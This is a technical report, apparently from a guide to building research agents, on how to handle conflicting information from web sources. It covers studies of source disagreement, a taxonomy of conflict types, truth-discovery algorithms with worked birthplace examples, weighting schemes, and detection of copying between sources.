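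Well-known sites made plain errors too. On 8 December 2011, American Airlines flight 119 was due to leave at 6:15 pm and arrive at 9:40 pm. Orbitz gave the wrong departure time, and three sites gave three different arrival times, with only FlightView's correct. Orbitz was still one of the best sources overall, with 98% of its values correct. The average for flight sites was 80%, partly because some had copied one another's errors.

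The scores for the stock sites are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues could not observe the true values. Instead, they took a vote among five popular sites and treated the winning value as correct. Of the five, Google Finance, Yahoo! Finance, NASDAQ and MSN Money each agreed with the vote on 91% to 94% of items, and Bloomberg on only 83%. Li and colleagues suggest that Bloomberg may have defined some statistics differently, including the price-to-earnings ratio (a company's share price divided by its earnings per share). If the other four sites calculated that ratio one way and Bloomberg another, Bloomberg would have lost the vote every time without making a mistake. An agent that dismissed Bloomberg as careless because of its 83% score might discard correct figures.

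### More recent measurements

These websites have changed a great deal since 2011, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on them. Newer measurements of other material suggest that contradictions are still common. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) found that Google Search results gave conflicting answers to about 25% of unambiguous questions, and at least three different answers to 10%. Almost 40% of "how" questions had conflicts, compared with about 20% of "who" questions.

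A single page of Google results can also contain conflicting answers. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) looked at 322 searches about pregnancy and baby care that produced both an AI-written summary and a highlighted extract from a website. The two were inconsistent in 32.3% of those searches. On questions such as how long or how much, they gave different numbers about a third of the time.

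The choice of search service affects how much contradiction an agent meets. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) sent the same 100 questions to three services and classified the excerpts they returned. Brave returned 79 excerpts that gave the correct answer and 63 that contradicted it, while Firecrawl returned 26 and 65. The margins of error are wide, but a Firecrawl user would have seen far more wrong answers for every right one.

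A single source can contradict itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and had an agent search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The agent flagged 44 of the facts, and people confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample. The true rate is probably higher, since the agent will have missed some contradictions.

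In a larger collection of confirmed contradictions, more than half were numerical, and many of those were off by exactly one, often in a date. The cause is sometimes visible in the numbers. François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table gave 1492 as the year the title was created. Somebody probably entered his birth year by mistake, and an agent that noticed this would have good reason to prefer 1515.

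The 21 flagged facts that people did not confirm are just as useful to anyone building an agent. Semnani and colleagues report that their system's usual false alarms came from mistaking rounding for contradiction, comparing figures from different years, confusing people who shared a name, and treating a Japanese album title and its English translation as two albums. The system also sometimes mixed up what someone believed with what was true. Writing out each claim's subject, date and unit would catch most of these errors.

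### Five kinds of disagreement

Once an agent knows why sources differ, it still has to decide what sort of answer to write. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) defines five types of search result and the response each calls for. The paper also introduces CONFLICTS, a dataset of 458 questions with about nine Google results for each. Two annotators labelled each question separately and settled their differences, then a third reviewed the label.

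| Type | Example question | Appropriate response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Give the answer plainly | 161 |
| Complementary answers | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the answers and explain what each one covers | 115 |
| Differing opinions or findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
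| Outdated information | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | Give the latest figure, with older ones as background if useful | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Leave out the false claim | 5 |

Complementary answers are apparent conflicts. For example, one airport can be the largest by area and another the busiest. The annotators classified answers as complementary if a single person could reasonably accept them all together, as with flight times measured from the gate and from the runway. Outdated information usually produces an apparent conflict too, because each figure was right when it was published. Misinformation and contradictory findings are the real conflicts. The numbers in the last column reflect how the researchers chose their questions, so they don't show how common each type is on the web.

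An agent often needs to read the full page to tell the types of disagreement apart. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", search excerpts gave three dates that seemed to contradict each other: 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles were about different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of a first car.

The models in the 2025 experiments were poor at recognising the type of disagreement. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right type for 65.3% of questions. When a question had a single correct answer, the models included it about 90% of the time, but without help even the best model responded in the appropriate way to only 68.3% of all questions. Telling the models the correct type raised the share of appropriate responses by 24 points on average.

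Real disputes caused the most trouble. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering handled only 36.2% of them appropriately, and it usually failed by giving only one side or leaning heavily towards it. When the model first had to name the type of conflict, its score on disputes rose to 73.3%, even though it often named the wrong type. Its score on questions without conflict fell slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%.

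### Recognising the type automatically

Current models notice disagreements much more easily than they explain them. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare a claim with each document separately and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim with both supporting and contradicting documents counted as a conflict. The method correctly identified whether there was a conflict in 93% of 2,293 examples, and when the researchers checked 50 of the mistakes, they traced 28 to faulty labels in the data. Many older methods can miss conflicts because they pool the documents and treat a claim as supported if any one of them agrees with it.

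Models are still far less accurate at identifying the type of conflict. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (October 2026), Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues tested 11 decision models on the CONFLICTS questions. Decision models assign probabilities to a fixed list of options instead of writing text, which makes them fast and cheap to run. They chose the right type for 50.0% to 67.0% of 406 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an ordinary language model, reached 70.0%, and giving it more time to think lowered its score to 66.7%.

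So a developer can do most of this work without a language model, though no system tested does it well. The paid decision models cost between 4 and 41 cents per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eight of the 11 combinations roughly matched Gemini's accuracy, at 25% to 37% of its cost, when Gemini received only the quarter of questions on which the decision model was least confident. They still gave the wrong type for around three in ten questions.

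Khatri and colleagues expected the models to use publication dates to recognise outdated pages, but removing every date made no measurable difference to accuracy. The models seem to have relied on phrases in the text, such as "former" or "as of". Such phrases would not help with the October jobs figures, because a release that gives 165,000 reads exactly like a current one, and only its date shows that BLS has since replaced the number. An agent should therefore compare publication dates as a separate step.

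The order in which a system asks its questions can also hide a dispute. In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the single question about type with five yes-or-no questions, and the system considered whether all the answers could be correct before it considered whether the topic was contested. A decision model called Jev 1.13 tended to reply that opposing opinions could all be correct, so the system classified 89 of 102 disputes as complementary answers. Asking about disputes first fixed most of these errors for Jev but made four other models perform worse than they had with the single question.

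False claims were also hard to detect. CONFLICTS contains only five natural examples of them, so Khatri and colleagues took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and changed the answer in one source to a plausible wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these as misinformation and 28% as having no conflict. The decision models detected between 7% and 67%, and the two that detected the most also raised the most false alarms.

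There is fairly good evidence that a correct diagnosis improves the final answer, but only weak evidence that a diagnosis with an error rate of nearly 40% does. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers without being given the type of disagreement, with a type it had predicted itself, and with the correct type. One grading model judged 87.9%, 91.6% and 95.3% of these answers appropriate, respectively. A second grader also preferred the answers written with the correct type but found no benefit from the predicted ones. Neither grader saw the search results.

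### When nothing shows which source is wrong

Two claims can match in subject, date, place, definition and unit and still disagree, with nothing in either source to show which is wrong. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested how models handle this with a benchmark, ConflictQA. Each question came with text passages and entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). Either source was enough to answer 802 of the questions, while another 430 required combining both. The researchers put invented evidence for a wrong answer into one of the two sources and warned the models that the evidence might conflict.

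All 12 models, none of which is current, did much worse when given false evidence. On the 802 questions, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer 87.3% of the time without false evidence, 51.9% when the text was wrong and 32.1% when the graph was wrong. On the 430 harder questions, its score fell from 82.8% to 55.6% with false text and from 58.1% to 33.7% with a false graph. The two starting scores differ because the correct evidence was arranged differently.

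A model that reported both answers got no credit for an exact match, even though reporting both would be the honest response to two equally plausible sources it had no way to check. A second score gave partial credit, and an answer that listed everything, true and false, would have earned two-thirds of a mark. If GPT-5.1 had done this on every question it failed when the graph was wrong, its partial-credit score would have been about 77%. Its actual score was 46.7%, so it must often have accepted the false answer outright.

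The models' choices depended partly on the format of the evidence. When they answered without reasoning first, they tended to favor the short, definite entries in the graph. Asking them to reason step by step made 11 of the 12 more accurate when the graph was wrong, but some weaker models became less accurate when the text was wrong. In one example, the text falsely said that Nixon died in Los Angeles, and GPT-4o gave that answer because it judged the passage more reliable for its "detailed context". The detail was worthless as evidence because a language model had been asked to write the false passages.

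The researchers also had models list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing one. On the 802 questions, this raised GPT-4o's exact-match score from 32.7% to 43.1% when the graph was wrong but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was wrong. It seems to have made the model less likely to favor the graph without making it much better at identifying the false source. Unlike the models in ConflictQA, a research agent can look things up, so it should go back to searching for the origin of each claim before trying to decide by reasoning which one is right.

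### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If an agent mistakes a dispute for an outdated page, it will hide the dispute from the reader. In the CONFLICTS results on fasting and diabetes, one source reports that small studies found weight loss and a reduced need for insulin, while another advises people with diabetes against fasting. Suppose the warning dates from 2019 and the favourable report from 2024. An agent that simply prefers recent sources would recommend fasting without mentioning the warning, even to a reader who takes insulin.

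An agent can also make the opposite mistake and report a dispute that doesn't exist. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model answered that 258 had done so by May 2022 and that other sources gave more than 260. It presented this as a disagreement, although the total had grown over time, and it missed the figure of 279 for March 2024, which was also in the search results. An agent could do the same with the jobs figures by reporting that sources differ over whether the United States added 165,000 or 144,000 jobs in October.

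Hiding a real dispute is usually worse than inventing one, because the reader sees a confident answer and has no reason to check it. A reader who sees an invented dispute can look into it, but this wastes time, and people who get many false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

The agent can reduce both risks by looking for evidence that something changed between the two dates. BLS published a revision, and the number of people who have ever visited the space station can only go up, so in both cases the later figure replaces the earlier one. A new study of fasting replaces an old warning only if the people who issued the warning withdraw it or the study shows why it was mistaken. If the agent finds no such change, it should keep both claims, with their dates, and treat the conflict as unresolved.

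## Estimating reliability from the pattern of agreement

An agent that can't resolve a conflict from the claims themselves can look at how the same sources did on other questions. Suppose it is collecting the revenues of 1,000 companies from five commercial databases, and two of them disagree about one company although the year, currency and definition match. If one of the two usually agrees with the other databases on the remaining 999 companies and the other often doesn't, the first is probably more reliable and its figure more likely to be correct. Truth discovery algorithms work this way, estimating the reliability of the sources and the correct answers together from the pattern of agreement alone.

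### How the algorithms work

Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, state the principle that these algorithms share. A source that often provides true information gets a high reliability score, and a claim that reliable sources support has a good chance of being true. This is circular, because the agent needs the true answers to score the sources and needs the scores to find the true answers. The algorithms deal with this by starting from a guess and improving it:

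1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, and choose the answer with the highest total.
3. Score each source by how often it gave the chosen answers, and turn the scores into new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers or the weights stop changing.

The first round is simply a majority vote. Later rounds can overturn the majority if the sources in the minority have better records.

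Some algorithms express the same idea as a minimisation problem. They look for the weights and answers that make this total as small as possible:

Σₒ Σₛ wₛ · d(vₛₒ, tₒ)

Here wₛ is the weight of source *s*, vₛₒ is its answer to question *o*, tₒ is the answer the algorithm chooses, and *d* measures how far apart the two answers are. For birthplaces, *d* can be 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numbers, it can be the squared difference, so that a height of 175 cm counts as much closer to 176 cm than to 185 cm. Disagreeing with a heavily weighted source adds a lot to the total, which pulls the chosen answers towards such sources. A source that is often far from the chosen answers adds less if its weight is low, so its weight falls. The weights need a constraint, because otherwise the algorithm could reduce the total to zero by giving every source a weight of zero. The algorithm usually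 holds the weights fixed while it finds the best answers, then holds the answers fixed while it finds the best weights, which is the same loop as before.

Other algorithms treat the claims as the outcome of a random process, in which a reliable source is more likely to state the true answer. They look for the answers and reliabilities that make the following probability as high as possible:

∏ₛ p(wₛ) · ∏ₒ [ p(tₒ) · ∏ₛ p(vₛₒ | tₒ, wₛ) ]

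The first two terms represent the user's prior beliefs, for example that a database built from audited accounts is usually right. The last term is the probability that a source of a given reliability would make the claim it made if a given answer were true.

### Three sources and six birthplaces

Li and colleagues' survey illustrates the method with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians.

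| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland | Virginia |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai | Three-way tie |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York | New York |

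Source 2 is right about all six. According to the survey, truth discovery also gets all six right, including Obama and Gandhi, the two that a majority vote can't. The survey gives only the results, so the calculation below is this report's own.

Gandhi's birthplace can't count towards the scores until the tie is broken, which leaves five questions. Source 1 agrees with the majority on two of them, and Sources 2 and 3 on four each. With so few questions, a raw percentage could easily reach 0% or 100%, so a smoothed score, (correct + 1) / (judged + 2), is safer. This gives 3/7 for Source 1 and 5/7 for each of the others.

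The simplest choice is to use these scores directly as votes. Kenya then gets 3/7 + 5/7 = 8/7 and Hawaii gets 5/7. None of the other four answers changes either, so the next round produces the same scores and the algorithm stops with Kenya as Obama's birthplace.

Another common choice is to convert each score *a* to log-odds, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). This weight is positive for a source that is right more often than wrong and negative for one that is more often wrong. Source 1 gets ln(3/4), or −0.29, and the others get ln(5/2), or 0.92. Kenya's total is 0.63 and Hawaii's is 0.92, so Hawaii wins. Sources 2 and 3 cancel out, and Source 1's poor record makes its vote for Kenya count against Kenya.

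Unfortunately, the algorithm also rejects Source 1's answer on Washington, which is right. Maryland beats Virginia by 0.92 to 0.63, so the new weights correct one answer but get another wrong. In the next round, the algorithm counts none of Source 1's answers as correct and still counts four each for Sources 2 and 3. Gandhi remains tied between Porbandar and Mumbai however long the algorithm runs.

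More rounds can't help because the pattern of agreement doesn't show whether Source 2 or Source 3 is more reliable. They agree with each other on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, and Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama, so each agrees with the other sources equally often. An algorithm could still reach the survey's answers by luck if it broke the tie on Gandhi at random and chose Porbandar. Source 2 would then be rated more reliable than Source 3, and the log-odds weights would get all six right. If it chose Mumbai, Source 3 would be rated more reliable, and the algorithm would settle on Maryland for Washington and Kenya for Obama.

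With log-odds weights, checking a single answer by hand removes the need for luck. Suppose someone confirms that Washington was born in Virginia, and the algorithm keeps that answer fixed. The answer for Obama changes to Hawaii as before, and the scores become 2/7, 6/7 and 4/7. In the next round Porbandar wins with 1.79, against 0.29 for Mumbai and −0.92 for Delhi, and all six answers are right. With direct votes, the majority already had Virginia, so the check doesn't change the scores and the answer for Obama is still Kenya.

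The choice of weighting therefore decided where the algorithm said Obama was born, and the weighting that worked is hard to defend. Log-odds suit questions with only two possible answers, where a source that is right 43% of the time does worse than a coin toss. A birthplace has many possible wrong answers, so a source that is right 43% of the time is quite informative. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) describes an algorithm called Accu that allows for this by using ln(*na*/(1 − *a*)), where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. If *n* is 2 or more, Source 1's weight becomes positive and the algorithm picks Kenya again. Accu's formula assumes that sources make their mistakes independently, but "Kenya" is a well-known false rumour that two sources could easily both have picked up.

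The margin between the totals also matters. If Kenya and Hawaii were the only possibilities, totals of 0.63 for Kenya and 0.92 for Hawaii would mean a 57% chance of Hawaii. An agent that reported only the winning answer would make a nearly even choice look settled.

### Scoring the sources of retrieved documents

Truth discovery was designed for tables, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to ordinary text. Its system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately and has a language model answer from that source's documents alone. Another program replaces any answer the documents don't support with "I don't know", and a third groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018". The result is a table much like the one of birthplaces.

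Before anyone uses the system, it scores its sources on a set of test questions, without needing to know the right answers. Every source starts with a weight of *v* = 1. The system then repeats these steps:

- For each question, choose the answer whose sources have the largest total weight.
- For each source, calculate *w* = (times it gave the chosen answer) / (questions it answered).
- Set the source's new weight to *v* = *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources.

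*N* is the largest number of different answers the sources could give. A source that is right only one time in *N* does no better than guessing, so it gets a weight of zero. In the birthplace table, where *N* is 3, the weights after the first round would be 0.2, 1.4 and 1.4, and Kenya would win by 1.6 to 1.4.

When a user asks a question, RA-RAG checks its sources from most to least reliable, stops once it has found four with relevant information, and takes a weighted vote. In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* came back. Of six sources, two answered November 2018, one answered November 2017, and three had nothing. The system had estimated the reliability of the two 2018 sources at 0.26 and 0.32, and that of the 2017 source at 0.89. The formula gives 2018 a total of 1.48 and 2017, the correct answer, a total of 4.34.

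Hwang and colleagues tested the system on simulated sources. The hardest version had nine sources, some right 90% of the time and the rest 10%. Each source had documents on about 60% of the questions. The system used 200 questions to score the sources and answered another 1,400. These results are for one of the three question sets, with a small model, Llama 3 8B, reading the documents.

| Bad sources out of nine | Majority vote | RA-RAG | Weighted vote using the true reliabilities |
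|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

Scoring did not help when only one source was bad, but it improved results by 23 percentage points when seven were. In that case, RA-RAG did as well as a system that was given each source's reliability in advance.

The method can find two good sources among seven bad ones because of how the researchers built the bad ones. For each question, they had a model invent nine wrong answers and gave each source that was due to be wrong one of these at random. With these settings, two good sources should agree on about 58 of the 200 scoring questions, and two bad sources on only about seven. If the bad sources had all repeated the same wrong answer, each pair of them would have agreed on about 59, and the seven would have outvoted the two good sources and received the best scores. The experiment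 shows that the method can handle a bad majority whose mistakes are scattered, but real sources often make the same mistakes.

A smaller test used real sources: two politicians and a breaking-news account on X. The system turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and looked for the answer in Google News. It estimated that 17.5% and 53.9% of the politicians' claims were true, against actual rates of 16.5% and 60.6%. For the X account, the estimate was 66.0% and the actual rate 73.8%. These are good estimates, but the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already examined the politicians' claims, so the news results may have included its fact-checks. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to specialised subjects, where there is less to check a claim against. Much compliance work deals with such subjects.

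The method is cheap once the scores exist. With 1,000 simulated sources, consulting all of them cost 9.6 cents per question and gave 78.0% accuracy, while stopping at four relevant sources cost less than a tenth of a cent and gave 76.8%.

### Leaving the weighing to a language model

Instead of using the algorithm, a developer might show a language model all the conflicting values and ask it to choose. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches on three collections of conflicting data: book authors listed by online sellers, film details from 15 websites, and the 2011 flight data that Li, Dong and colleagues collected from 38 websites. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of the method's answers that were right with the share of right answers it found. A perfect score is 1.

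| Method | Books | Films | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Best of three truth-discovery algorithms | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best general prompt | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best subject-specific prompt | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The language model beat the algorithms on all three collections only when the prompt used words specific to the subject, such as "book" and "seller" instead of "entity" and "source". The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini on books but scored 0.34 on flights. About 77% of the flight values it gave were right, so it must have omitted most of the values it should have given.

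The researchers also replaced the flight numbers with meaningless labels to check whether the model was remembering timetables. Its best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905. They didn't run this check on books or films, where the model may well have already known the authors and directors.

On flights, the model probably won because it read the data better, since it saw one flight at a time and had no record of how each website had done on the others. The websites wrote times in different formats, and Kucuk and colleagues note that this held back the algorithms, which match values by how they are written. The comparison also left out Accu, which had found about 91% of the correct values on the same flight data in Waguih and Berti-Équille's tests. The two studies scored their results differently, so we can't conclude that Accu would have matched the model, but its result is a reason to doubt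 that language models have made the older algorithms obsolete. It seems sensible to have a language model read and match the answers and an algorithm weigh them, as RA-RAG does.

The agent could then show the scores to the language model and let it decide, but whether this works depends heavily on the model. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models pairs of conflicting reports, one from a source that had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other from a source right in four of eight. Most of the larger models could identify the better record nearly every time. The researchers then swapped the two records, left everything else unchanged and measured how far the models' choices moved. If a model always followed the better record, its choices would move by 100 percentage points.

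| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

To find out whether a model uses reliability scores, a developer has to swap the scores and see whether the model's answer changes. Asking the model which source is better won't show this.

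Instructions helped some models. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points, and a set of organised records with a rule for weighing the evidence raised it to 64.4. None of these treatments changed the effect much for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

Models seem to follow recency more easily than reliability labels. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models on a written summary and a series of 16 readings that pointed to opposite predictions, asking whether a risk would be high or low a minute later. When one source was newer, it was always right, and the models usually followed it. When one source was marked as unreliable, the other was always right, but most models made considerably more mistakes.

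Instead of reliability scores, this test used a note warning that the text came from incomplete or corrupted observations, or left out half of the readings. The eight remaining readings still showed a trend, so a model that followed them wasn't necessarily ignoring a warning. The models are also small and no longer current. Still, the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model may not use the evidence about reliability it is shown.

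Models have trouble applying even their own opinions of a source. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a different figure, and measured how much the models changed their answers. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers asked the models to rate the site first, the correlation with the models' own ratings was 0.46. That is much higher, but the models still often followed a source they had rated low or disregarded one they had rated high. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current models may do better.

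It is safest for ordinary software to calculate the vote and for the model to report the result. However, the model may defer too readily to a truth-discovery program's output. In another test, Carletti and colleagues added a forecast from an outside tool that contradicted the readings or the summary and was always wrong. When the forecast came after the correct evidence, some models followed it nearly every time. The program should therefore give the model the losing answers, the sources behind them and the margin as well as the winner.

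### Where the method breaks down

A research agent often uses a source only once or twice in a job, which is far too little to judge its reliability. If a source is right on four questions out of five, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be between 38% and 96%. If it is right on 160 out of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%. These ranges assume that the right answers are known. Truth discovery has only its own estimates of them, so the real uncertainty is greater. An agent that answers one-off questions would need to keep scores from earlier jobs or test its sources in advance, as RA-RAG does. In the five-database example, the 1,000 companies provide plenty of evidence without either step.

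Most of the algorithms also assume that a source is equally reliable on every question, which fits the flight data poorly. Under the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.99 for scheduled departure times but 0.84 for actual ones, because the websites generally agreed about the timetable but often disagreed about when flights actually left. A single score for each website would hide this difference. Li and colleagues' survey describes methods that score a source separately for each subject or type of fact, but each score then rests on fewer questions. It would be reasonable to start with one score per source and split it only where there are enough answers to show a difference.

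Reliability also changes over time. Hwang and colleagues give the example of someone hacking a trustworthy account to spread false information. The account's good score would make the false claims more persuasive until the next update.

Differences in definition can also ruin the scores, as they may have done for Bloomberg in the 2011 stock data. The agent therefore has to remove apparent conflicts before scoring.

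The most serious problem arises when most sources make the same mistake. Because the first round is a majority vote, sources that share a mistake raise one another's scores, and later rounds can make the result worse. Waguih and Berti-Équille simulated 50 sources, 80% of which always gave false answers. When the sources gave only a few different answers to each question, most of the algorithms did worse than random guessing, and between 10% and 40% of the values they accepted were true. The algorithms did better as the number of different answers grew, because each false answer then received fewer votes. Copying makes shared mistakes much more common, and an algorithm that ignores copying will count one error several times.

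The example of Washington's birthplace suggests that checked answers are the best protection. According to the survey, even a small set of known answers can improve the results. For the revenue figures, somebody could look up the audited accounts of 50 companies, including some on which the databases disagree, and use those accounts to set the starting weights.

Waguih and Berti-Équille compared 12 algorithms on five real datasets and found that a different one performed best on each. The table gives precision, the share of accepted values that were true.

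| Data | Winner | Winner's precision | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books | MLE | 100% | 98.0% |
| Flights | Accu | 91.1% | 82.1% |
| Weather | TruthFinder | 64.4% | 63.1% |
| City populations | AccuNoDep | 85.4% | 82.1% |
| Biographies | 2-Estimates | 70.9% | 70.7% |

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they seem. MLE needed the book data in a special format, and judging by its other scores, the reformatted test probably contained no false claims for it to reject. The weather test treated AccuWeather's website as the truth, so it partly measured agreement with AccuWeather. The settings that suited the book data weren't the best for the other collections, and two of the algorithms gave different results each time they ran.

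On average the winner beat a majority vote by 3.2 points, and a user wouldn't have known in advance which algorithm would win. Waguih and Berti-Équille conclude that none has a clear advantage given the extra running time. That seems too harsh for the flights, where Accu gained nine points over a majority vote. It took 120 times as long, but that was 59 seconds instead of half a second for nearly three million claims. Much of the gain seems to have come from discounting copied claims, since AccuNoDep, a version of Accu without that feature, did worse than a majority vote on the same data.

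Given these results, an agent's developer should start with a majority vote and test a few algorithms against it on a sample of questions with known answers. If none clearly beats the vote, the extra complexity isn't worth adding.

### Why it can't settle what the law is

Truth discovery assumes that each source reports, sometimes incorrectly, a fact that exists independently of the sources. This holds for a plane's arrival time but not for a statutory deadline, which the statute itself creates.

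In the earlier example, the statute gives 21 days for an appeal and nine web pages give 30. If an agent treats the statute as one more source, the algorithm chooses 30 days in the first round and marks the statute as wrong. If the same pages are out of date on several other deadlines, the statute's score falls further with each one, until the algorithm rates the only text that sets the deadlines as its least reliable source.

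The developer could prevent this by giving the statute an enormous weight. The agent would then reach the right answer, but only because someone had already worked out which text was controlling, and the scores of the other sources would make no difference.

Good records are also less useful in law than for flight times. On the day an amendment changes a deadline, every guide that nobody has updated becomes wrong, even if it had been correct for ten years. The guides' long agreement and high scores are then evidence only about the old rule.

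An agent can still use the scores for work around a legal question, such as choosing which guide to open first or establishing facts on which the law depends. If the day a notice arrived is in dispute, for example, the agent can weigh the postal record against the recipient's log like any other conflicting reports. It then has to read the statute to find out how many days the recipient had.

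## Counting independent sources

Ten web pages that repeat one press release are one piece of evidence. Suppose a company announces that it employs 4,000 people, and that announcements like this are right nine times in ten. If ten websites copy the number without checking it, they are all right or all wrong, so there is still a one-in-ten chance that the number is false. If ten people had each counted the staff separately with the same accuracy, the chance that all ten made the same mistake would be negligible, but a majority vote treats the two cases the same.

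False reports spread this way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines. Copying is also routine in ordinary news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports finding a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share must be higher, because the sample left out most of the collection and the software couldn't recognise rewritten articles. Of 150 matched pairs that the paper classifies, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were licensed content and eight were press releases. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

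### Shared errors reveal copying

Many websites copy from others without saying so. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) look for copying by comparing sources' answers. Two sources may give the same right answer without copying. But there are usually many ways to be wrong, so independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

Suppose each source is wrong with probability ε, each question has *n* equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes a share *c* of its answers from another source. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability ε²/*n*. If one copies from the other, the probability is *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n*. The table uses ε = 20%, *n* = 10 and *c* = 80%.

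| On one question, the two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | × 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | × 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as much evidence of copying as about 20 shared right answers.

*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with the capitals of five US states. Two sources agreed on four capitals, but three of those answers were wrong, including Miami for Florida. The method put the probability of copying above 99.9%. For two other sources that agreed on four correct capitals, the probability was only 21%.

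Dong and colleagues use one iterative loop to estimate which sources copy from others, how accurate each source is, and which answers are right. They account for copying from the first round because otherwise the mistakes a source shares with its copiers can win the vote and be taken for correct answers they share.

Dong and colleagues compared ways of combining sources, using author lists from 877 online bookstores, and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. A majority vote got 71% right. Weighting the stores by accuracy alone raised this to 79%, allowing for copying alone raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Ten of the stores each appeared to have more than ten copiers, but a vote among only those ten got 58% right, so being copied is poor evidence that a source is accurate. In the 2011 flight data, removing websites with copied data raised the precision of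 the majority answer from 0.864 to 0.927.

The method is weaker when one wrong answer is common, such as an old number or the rumour about Obama's birthplace. A shared misspelling of a name or the same two swapped digits is better evidence of copying. The method also needs many questions that both sources answer, and the bookstore study only compared stores with at least ten books in common. An agent with a single question has to rely more on the text of the pages.

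### How much a vote should count

The Accu algorithm, which Dong and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gives a source of accuracy *A* a vote worth

ln( *nA* / (1 − *A*) )

The source gives the true answer with probability *A* and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore how many times more likely the source is to give an answer if that answer is true than if it is false.

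Suppose an agent is trying to identify which of a company's 11 subsidiaries owns a factory, so there is one right answer and *n* = 10 wrong ones. A trade register that is right 90% of the time names one subsidiary. Two business directories, each right 60% of the time, both name the same other subsidiary.

- The register's vote is ln(10 × 0.9 / 0.1) = ln 90 = 4.50.
- Each directory's vote is ln(10 × 0.6 / 0.4) = ln 15 = 2.71.

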